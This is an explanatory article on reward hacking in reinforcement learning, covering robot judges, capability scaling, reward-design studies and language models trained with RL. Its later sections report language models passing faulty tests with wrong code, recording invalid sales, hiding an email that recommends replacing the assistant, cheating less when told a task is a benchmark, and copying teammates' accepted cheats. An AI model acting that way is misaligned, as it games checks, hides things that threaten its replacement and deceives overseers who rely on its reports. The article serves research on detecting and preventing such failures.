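A camera image records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a hand anywhere on the line between the camera and the object covers the object in the picture. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the camera and the hand hovers 10 cm in front of it. The hand then looks only about 11 percent larger than it would at the object, which is hard to notice in a two-second clip with nothing to compare it with.

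Hovering is also much easier to learn than grasping. A clip with the hand over the object probably looked better than one with the hand off to the side, so the reward model learned to predict a high reward for it. Once hovering looked the same as holding, it earned about as much reward, and the agent did not have to learn how to close its fingers around the object without knocking it away.

The agent tried many hand positions, and training reinforced the ones that people approved of. The agent did not need any concept of an evaluator for this to happen. When Krakovna and colleagues write that it "learned to fool the human evaluator", they are describing the result.

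The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easy for the evaluators to judge. Hovering and grasping now looked different, so people could consistently prefer a real grasp and the reward model could learn from their answers. A second camera to one side should also work, because a hand hovering in front of the object in one view would appear beside it in the other. Neither change would show how hard the fingers press, so evaluators might still approve a grip that damages the object.

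### Feedback that stops too early

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the human feedback at the beginning of training. The reward model then learns only from clips of an unskilled policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the predicted rewards become unreliable.

In Pong, a simple computer version of table tennis, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This is probably because an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

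More feedback would not have helped with the gripper. A person who sees an endless rally can recognise the problem and prefer a clip in which the agent scores. But people watching the robot hand from the same camera would have kept approving of the hovering, and each answer would have reinforced the high reward the model predicted for it. Continued feedback can correct the reward model where it mispredicts people's judgements, but those judgements are reliable only if people can see what the agent is doing.

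### Replacing the person with a vision-language model

Many robotics researchers now use a *vision-language model* as the judge. This is a neural network, trained on images and text, that can answer questions about pictures. The model receives the robot's camera images and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and a program converts its answer into a reward. This saves human labour, and one model can judge any task that someone can put into words.

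Several recent systems judge a robot's behaviour in different ways. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole episode from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models to judge individual images. The first decides which of two images is closer to the goal, the second rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is complete. The model in *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares an earlier and a later moment, each seen from several cameras. It estimates what fraction of the remaining task the robot completed in between, or how much progress it lost.

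Such models need examples of failure, but most recorded robot episodes are successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore paired successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to show partial progress. Without these added examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

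Wu and colleagues instead assumed that each image in a demonstration shows more progress than the ones before it. This requires no human labels, but pauses and detours also count as progress.

### Closed drawers with full marks

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes whose scores people had checked. The larger of their own two models had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robotics, averaged 0.91. These general models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

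The team then used two of the models to train a real robot arm and compared the results with those of training on a person's judgement of success.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to a person. It gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, an error much like the one the human evaluators made in 2017. When the team prompted Gemini to describe the closed-drawer video, it generated an account in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues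 suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

A policy can learn to produce such errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, especially when the camera images left out part of the scene.

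Schroeder and colleagues trained their own judge to describe what has changed between moments before it gives a score. Its training data include episodes with random mistakes and video segments played backwards, so that it also learns from examples of progress being undone. Robots that started with random policies and received no other reward learned 24 of 40 tasks with this judge and fewer than 10 with each of the others.

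A judge's accuracy can also fall sharply on new tasks. Tan and colleagues report that their model correctly classified the outcome of 92.8 percent of 180 episodes of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. But *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks such as inserting a memory stick into a narrow socket, the same model recognised only 8 of 30 failed episodes. Robometer, another reward model for robots, recognised 6. Both recognised nearly all the successes, so most of their errors were failures classified as successes. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method. It recognised all 30 failures but relies on recordings of successes and failures at the same task.

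### When success and the wrong drawer rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a policy can learn a new kind of failure from a judge that a designer might consider safe because it separates successes from failures and the policy succeeds more often after training. They trained simulated arms to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer as the judge. The success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose slightly more, from 14 to 25 percent. With the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 14 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

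The team then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each version.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer rates for Robometer and the simulator's record differ by 14 percentage points. This difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points, but it agrees with the simulations.

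Robometer passed the accuracy check because the arm achieved very little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's episodes, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. If the arm opened the wrong drawer in the failed episode, the figure drops to 54 percent, only slightly better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the policy for moving far from its initial behaviour. The best policy under this kind of training produces each outcome with a frequency proportional to

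initial frequency × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 17 percent of episodes are successes and 14 percent open the wrong drawer, both with a score of 0.6, while the other 69 percent achieve little and score 0.2. If β is 0.4, training changes the three shares to 30, 25 and 45 percent. Even if the wrong drawer scored only 0.5, its share would still grow to 20 percent, because it would still score far above the failures it replaces. Ranking success first is therefore not enough.

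The calculation needs only episodes from the initial policy, so a designer can do it before training. Luo and colleagues used it on a task where the arm had to stack a particular cube but could pick up a decoy instead. They predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent. The rate did not increase in the other two.

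### Repairing the judge

Some fixes, such as the depth cues and extra cameras, give the judge a better view. Tan and colleagues' model classified 83.9 percent of outcomes correctly with one camera and 92.8 percent with several. The robot's hand often hides the object from one camera, for example when it covers a block during stacking, but another camera may still show it.

Tan and colleagues also check for unfamiliar situations, in which the model might give a high score by mistake. The model estimates progress twice, comparing the current images first with the start of the task and then with the goal. If the two estimates disagree, the program gives the new score little weight. This can catch some errors, but both estimates come from the same network and the same images, so they can be wrong in the same way.

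How the designer turns scores into rewards also matters. If the reward is simply the increase in the agent's progress score, discounting in effect adds a small reward for every step spent in a high-scoring state. An agent may then wait near the goal instead of risking a mistake. Tan and colleagues used potential-based shaping to remove this incentive, with the progress score as the potential. On three real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 85 percent with this shaping and 41 percent without it. However, the task also counts as complete when the same model's progress score reaches 0.95. Shaping doesn't change this test, so an agent could still receive the completion reward for a false success.

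Before Robometer scored an episode, Luo and colleagues' program redrew the images with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original position. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have moved nothing, so it no longer earned a high score. On the real arm, this removed nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures while success still rose.

### What a judge changes for the designer

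A judge spares the designer from anticipating every way a formula could go wrong. People watching the Lego arm would probably have noticed that the brick was upside down and not in the arm's grip, even if nobody had warned them about flipping. The designer instead has to make sure the images show what matters and that the judge pays attention to it.

Mistakes are also harder to locate. A programmer can find a wrong reference point by reading the reward function, but a reward model with billions of weights has no line that specifies which drawer counts, so someone has to compare its scores with an independent measurement of the outcome. Luo and colleagues could do this because their simulator recorded the position of every drawer. A team with equally reliable sensors on a real robot could often write the reward by hand and would have less need for a reward model.

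Using a vision-language model also brings back the problem of feedback that stops too early. Wu and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while the policy trained, as in the Pong experiment, and so did Luo and colleagues. Models trained on many robots and tasks draw on far more data than a few early clips from one agent, and a fixed model does not always fail. In simulation, Wu and colleagues found that their progress scores agreed better with the simulator after the policy had trained on them than before. But the policy's success rate rose only from 56 to 59 percent, so the policy may not have changed enough to expose the reward model's weak points.

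Re-rendering also brings back a handwritten rule, because it assumes that only the objects named in the instruction matter. That works for opening one of several drawers. But if a box blocked the drawer, the robot would have to move the box first, and the re-rendered images wouldn't show the judge that progress.

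## Whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more

With a larger network or a longer run, Wu and colleagues' policy might have reached weak points in the reward model that it missed. If so, a reward that works well today could fail after an upgrade to a faster computer, even with the same formula. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different abilities on the same faulty rewards.

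### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The team used four simulators. In the first, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among other cars that follow a standard model of human driving. The second simulates an epidemic with data from Austin, Texas. Every day the policy tightens, loosens or keeps the social distancing rules, which have five levels. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. The third simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. The last is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

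For each simulator, the team wrote down a true reward and at least one proxy that differed from it. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. Some proxies were *misweighted*, with the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Others had an *ontological* fault and used the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as average speed instead of commute time for traffic flow. One had the wrong *scope* and measured speed only near the point where cars merge.

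The team then varied the number of weights in the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
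| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Health costs penalised too little | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting instead of game score | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes, gradually |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, so whether the same increase in ability does harm can depend on how the reward is faulty. This proportion is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail in this way, because the researchers invented the faults.

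### The car that never merged

In one of the traffic cases, a self-driving car is on a ramp leading onto a busy highway. The true objective was to keep the average commute short and acceleration low. The proxy replaced commute time with average speed, which seems equivalent.

With smaller networks, the car joined the highway and slowed the traffic there slightly. With larger ones, it stopped on the ramp and stayed there. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway no longer had to make room and greatly outnumbered those on the ramp. But the average commute became much longer, because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

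An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second and arrive after 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 average 22 metres per second and arrive after about 45 seconds. The average speed of all 20 cars rises from 20 to 20.9 metres per second. But if the stopped car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends after 300 seconds, the average commute rises from 50 to at least 58 seconds. This happens because one stopped car can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth, but its travel time keeps growing until it moves.

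The proxy therefore had a wrong optimum from the start. The smaller networks learned a behaviour that earned less proxy reward but happened to be the one the designers wanted. Stopping a car is easy, so these networks presumably could have stopped but failed to discover that stopping earned more reward. A designer who had tested only those networks would have seen the car merge as intended and had no reason to doubt the proxy.

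### Sudden drops in the true reward

Pan and colleagues use the term *phase transition* for a sharp fall in the true reward when an agent reaches some threshold of ability and switches to a different kind of behaviour. They found four phase transitions among the nine cases. These worry them because they are hard to predict from the results of smaller networks, so a designer who extends the trend to a larger network will predict the wrong outcome.

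The phase transition in the epidemic simulator is less clearly a failure than the stopped car. The larger network tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care numbers and average restrictions low. Its policy scored lower on the true reward because that reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions while few people were visibly ill. Some health officials might well prefer the larger network's policy.

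Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure also depends on whether the patient wants the cheapest treatment or the safest one. Larger networks did more to reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. The team priced a unit of insulin at $0.32 and a visit to the emergency room at $1,350, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, the larger networks' treatment cost the patient more overall.

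As a check, the team varied three other abilities, each in a single simulator. They trained agents for longer on the version of Riverraid in which smooth movement counts too little. The true reward at first rose with the proxy reward and then fell, even though larger networks had not lowered it under the same proxy. In the traffic simulator, they varied how finely the policy could adjust a car's acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic simulator, they gave the policy better information by increasing the rate of random testing. This tended to lower the true reward slightly and had no clear effect on the proxy reward.

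The results for acceleration and testing are weak evidence that more capable agents are better at exploiting a reward, because the agents gained no proxy reward from their new abilities. The main evidence comes from the results for network size and, in one game, training time.

Checking beforehand that a proxy correlates with the true reward may not reveal that the proxy is bad. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, once with a policy from the first 1 percent of training and once with the policy that earned the most proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, including some in which training on the proxy lowered the true reward. It was usually lower for the trained policy, but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed had a negative correlation. A proxy can evidently agree with the true reward on ordinary behaviour and still rank one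 unusual behaviour far too high, and training on the proxy favours that behaviour.

### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

In a real city or hospital, the true reward may be measurable only occasionally. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could detect a harmful policy without it. They gave the program a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and approved. At regular intervals during an episode, the program compared how likely the trusted policy and the unknown policy were to choose each action in the same situation. It then used either the average or the range of these differences as a suspicion score.

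The table shows how often a program gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scores would do this 50 percent of the time.

| Faulty reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in too few places | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
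| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither method worked everywhere, and a third, which averaged a different measure of distance, did worse than guessing on the epidemic. Averaging may miss a policy that behaves normally on most days but differently on a few crucial days, such as those before a wave of infections. The samples were also small. The epidemic set had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. The program ranked 37 of them correctly, or 88.1 percent.

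A designer could also penalise a policy during training for a high suspicion score. Pan and colleagues warn that the policy would then be optimising against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to this. A more basic problem is that these detectors measure how far a policy departs from the trusted one, so a much better policy could also receive a high score.

### Move 37

The standard example of a departure for the better is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that shocked players thought the operator might have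 made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since adopted the idea. A detector that used a human professional as its trusted policy would probably have flagged the move as suspicious.

Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 in Go and the overturned Lego brick at opposite ends of one spectrum. They argue that the same ingenuity produced both, and that whether people welcomed the result depended on whether the task was specified correctly. Pan and colleagues concluded that reward hacking will become more pronounced as networks grow unless designers take countermeasures. The Go example is consistent with that conclusion but limits it to flawed rewards.

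Go is unusually safe in this respect because its rules define winning, so a reward for winning is the true objective and not a proxy. A simulated board also behaves exactly like a wooden one, so there is no faulty physics to exploit. The remaining danger is that an agent gets stuck in a local optimum, which better search helps it escape. Silver describes how a later version, AlphaGo Zero, discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own.

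More capable agents can do better on the true objective even when their reward is flawed. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose too, even though the proxy seems poorly suited to a shooting game. Under the same reward, some agents instead found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, and so received a high reward without flying.

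A more capable agent gets closer to the highest return available. This can help it escape a local optimum, but also makes it more likely to find a wrong optimum or a loophole. A better learner would probably have given up flipping the Lego brick and flinging the pancake, which earned less than the intended behaviour. Better learning would not have sent the CoastRunners boat to the finish, because circling earned more. The hide-and-seek agents started riding boxes so late in training that a shorter experiment would not have revealed the flaw in the physics.

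Krakovna and colleagues expect that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. Researchers have also proposed a formal theory of hackable rewards to define when a proxy is safe to optimise.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on mathematics and programming problems that a program can mark. A model may earn its reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether such training makes models more inclined to exploit flaws in other tasks.

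 They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want.

- In two programming settings, one easy and one hard, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code can pass them all.
- In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty and the marking program checks little more than the format, so an invented answer passes.
- A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.
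- A customer service agent can withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better assistant.
- In two multiple-choice settings, the model learns in advance that a wrong or harmful answer will score highest.

All the leading models in the study, most of them from 2025, exploited the task at least sometimes in more than half of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

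To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the team compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first to reason, mainly with reinforcement learning. The second model exploited the tasks 32 to 170 percent more often than the first. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the rate of exploitation roughly quadrupled in the programming and data-entry settings and rose by 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase reflects skill, since some of the first models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

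Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. The team raised the reasoning limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for some models and switched the others from low to high reasoning. All six models exploited the tasks more often overall with more reasoning, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it, so longer reasoning does not simply give a model more time to look for exploits.

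The team also tried two changes to the instructions. In the three settings with an impossible task, they told the model what to do if it could not finish. This sharply reduced cheating by the OpenAI and xAI models but did not help the others overall. It worked best in data entry, where the cheating rate fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. In all eight settings, they also tried forbidding the specific exploit, although outside an experiment a designer seldom knows in advance which exploit to forbid. The ban nearly eliminated invalid sales but made less difference in programming.

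### How far the comparison with robots goes

The comparison with robots is loose, because the models in these tests received no reward for cheating. The Lego arm flipped its brick because flipping had earned reward in the same simulator. A language model reads how its work will be marked and responds with behaviour it learned in other training. Pan and colleagues could also vary only the size of a network, whereas commercial language models differ in their data and in how hard their developers have trained them not to cheat.

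Experiments that train language models directly on a flawed reward are more relevant here, but their results conflict on whether larger models hack more. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8 percent at the end of training, while most models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45 to 50 percent, a jump that resembles an ability threshold. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reports that larger models hacked less, although one with 32 billion parameters still had a rate of 11.9 percent under the better of two rewards.

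The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement, because a more capable model is also better at earning reward by solving the task properly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that returned to hacking during training after a period of solving problems properly. When the researchers switched to easier problems, one of the two never returned to hacking. When they instead limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both returned to it sooner. On this evidence, hacking depends on how much reward a model can earn by solving problems properly compared with hacking.

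In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 30 large programming tasks. They measured hacking as the difference between a program's pass rate on tests the model could see and its pass rate on hidden tests that combined the same features. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. However, this measure also counts it as hacking when a weak model tries honestly but fails the hidden tests.

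Among the newest models, high ability can go with little cheating. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan compiles by running models through 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of November 2026, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6 percent. Such figures may understate cheating by models that recognise a test, a problem with no counterpart in the robot cases. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

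Cheating can also spread between language model agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed other models ten programs by a small model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85 percent of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can mean that a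 model is unwilling to use a trick or cannot work out how.

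## How experts tune rewards by trial and error

When a trained policy does something unwanted, designers usually change the reward and train again, as the researchers did in Irpan's story about the hammer. This is *trial-and-error reward design*, in which designers write a reward, train a policy, look at the result, change the reward and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote to researchers who had published papers on self-driving cars. Researchers on eight of the papers described how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight teams had used trial and error.

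### A crash that scored better than staying parked

Watching a trained policy reveals only the faults it happens to display. Knox and colleagues checked the rewards themselves by comparing the returns for two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, which anyone would prefer, the car stays parked. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

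Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how a reward can score crashing above staying parked. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing finishes with 3, while a parked car finishes with 0. One published reward gave a car 0.5 per step for driving at 60 km/h and subtracted 10 for a collision, so 20 steps at that speed were enough to offset a crash.

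The other two rewards ranked the drives correctly but did too little to discourage frequent crashes. One gave +1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a very small penalty for each step. Ten successful crossings therefore offset one crash, and a car that crashed on one trip in 12 would still have earned more than a car that never moved.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for each of nine rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 has. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but with a gap this wide, even a large error in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

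A designer may have a reason to penalise crashes lightly, because a heavy penalty can teach a car that still drives poorly not to move at all, just as penalties for force taught robot hands to touch nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found no blatant exploits, such as cars going in circles, in the driving papers it reviewed, and suggests that designers had probably noticed any and adjusted the reward to remove them. A reward that favours crashing over parking is harder to notice. If a trained car crashes often, the designer cannot tell from a video whether the reward is wrong or the car has not finished learning.

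Shaping rewards complicate this further. Of 19 driving papers, 13 clearly used them, for example to keep cars near the centre of the lane or to discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight described its shaping rewards separately from the true objective or discussed the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

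### One small grid and 5,196 rewards

Driving has no agreed true objective, so nobody can calculate exactly how far a driving reward departs from one. Booth and colleagues therefore used Hungry Thirsty, a much simpler task whose true objective is a number.

The agent moves around a grid of squares, with food in one corner, water in another and walls blocking some moves. At each of 200 steps, it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

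A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each state, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the true objective exactly, since its return is the number of steps without hunger.

Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action, to train ten agents with each reward in each of several settings. The settings differed in the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much the agent changes its estimates after each step. The team ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training.

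If some rewards were simply better than others, the rankings would be similar in every setting. The team measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, a *rank correlation* that compares the order of every pair of rewards in two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The team also compared four learning algorithms, three of them deep (PPO, A2C and DDQN), on a smaller set of 107 rewards because deep reinforcement learning takes longer.

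| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on about 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Knowing which of two rewards did better at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore barely helps predict which is better at 0.8.

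Part of this disagreement is noise. Averages over ten agents per reward are imprecise, which lowers the correlation between any two rankings. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. When the team repeated the test with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank by almost half but was still large and statistically significant. In 1,000 new runs at each discount factor, another reward averaged about 94,000 fed steps with 0.8 and 13,000 with 0.99.

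A designer can tune a reward so closely to one algorithm or setting that it works badly with others, a problem Booth and colleagues call *reward overfitting*. This can make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a benchmark's designers tuned its reward with one algorithm, a newer algorithm may score worse only because the reward does not suit it.

Designers can also overfit a humanoid robot's reward to one algorithm. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) tested their own algorithm with a walking reward that designers had apparently tuned for PPO. The simulated robot walked naturally with PPO, but with FastTD3 it jerked its arms too abruptly for the policy to be usable on a real robot. The team added stronger penalties until FastTD3 produced a smooth walk, but PPO then learned slowly under the new reward and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

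### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to solve Hungry Thirsty. All had done research with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They earned $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

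None of the experts needed a shaping reward, because every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Still, 97 percent shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

To test the final rewards, the team calculated the best policy under each one without training an agent. A reward was valid if its best policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the true objective did. The share of valid rewards fell from 83 percent with food and water in neighbouring corners to 47 percent with them as far apart as possible. The task placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the hardest layout.

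The team also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. It trained new agents with every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent), an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. One participant, P20, first tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

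The 68 percent figure depends on a generous definition. An earlier reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, only four per episode, with any one of the three algorithms. The team did not check whether the final reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm and settings. Some of the 15 may therefore have picked a worse reward without tuning it to that setup.

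The test for validity is stronger evidence because it involves no learning algorithm and almost no randomness. More than half of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of a very small grid.

### Why drinking for ever earned the most

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, so Booth and colleagues could trace many of the mistakes to the habit of ranking states from best to worst and assigning rewards to match. Participant P25 ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best, followed by being only hungry, being only thirsty, and being both. P25 turned this ranking into the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P23 chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

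| State | True objective | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under P25's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever. A rough calculation shows why. It ignores discounting and assumes that the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty. Such an agent is always hungry and earns 0.3 per step.

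Suppose the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. With a 10 percent chance of thirst at each step, it can then eat for about nine steps on average before it has to go back.

- Nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- Nine steps of eating, fed and not thirsty: 9 × 1.0 = 9.0
- One more step of eating, on which it gets thirsty: −0.35
- Nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1.0 = −9.0
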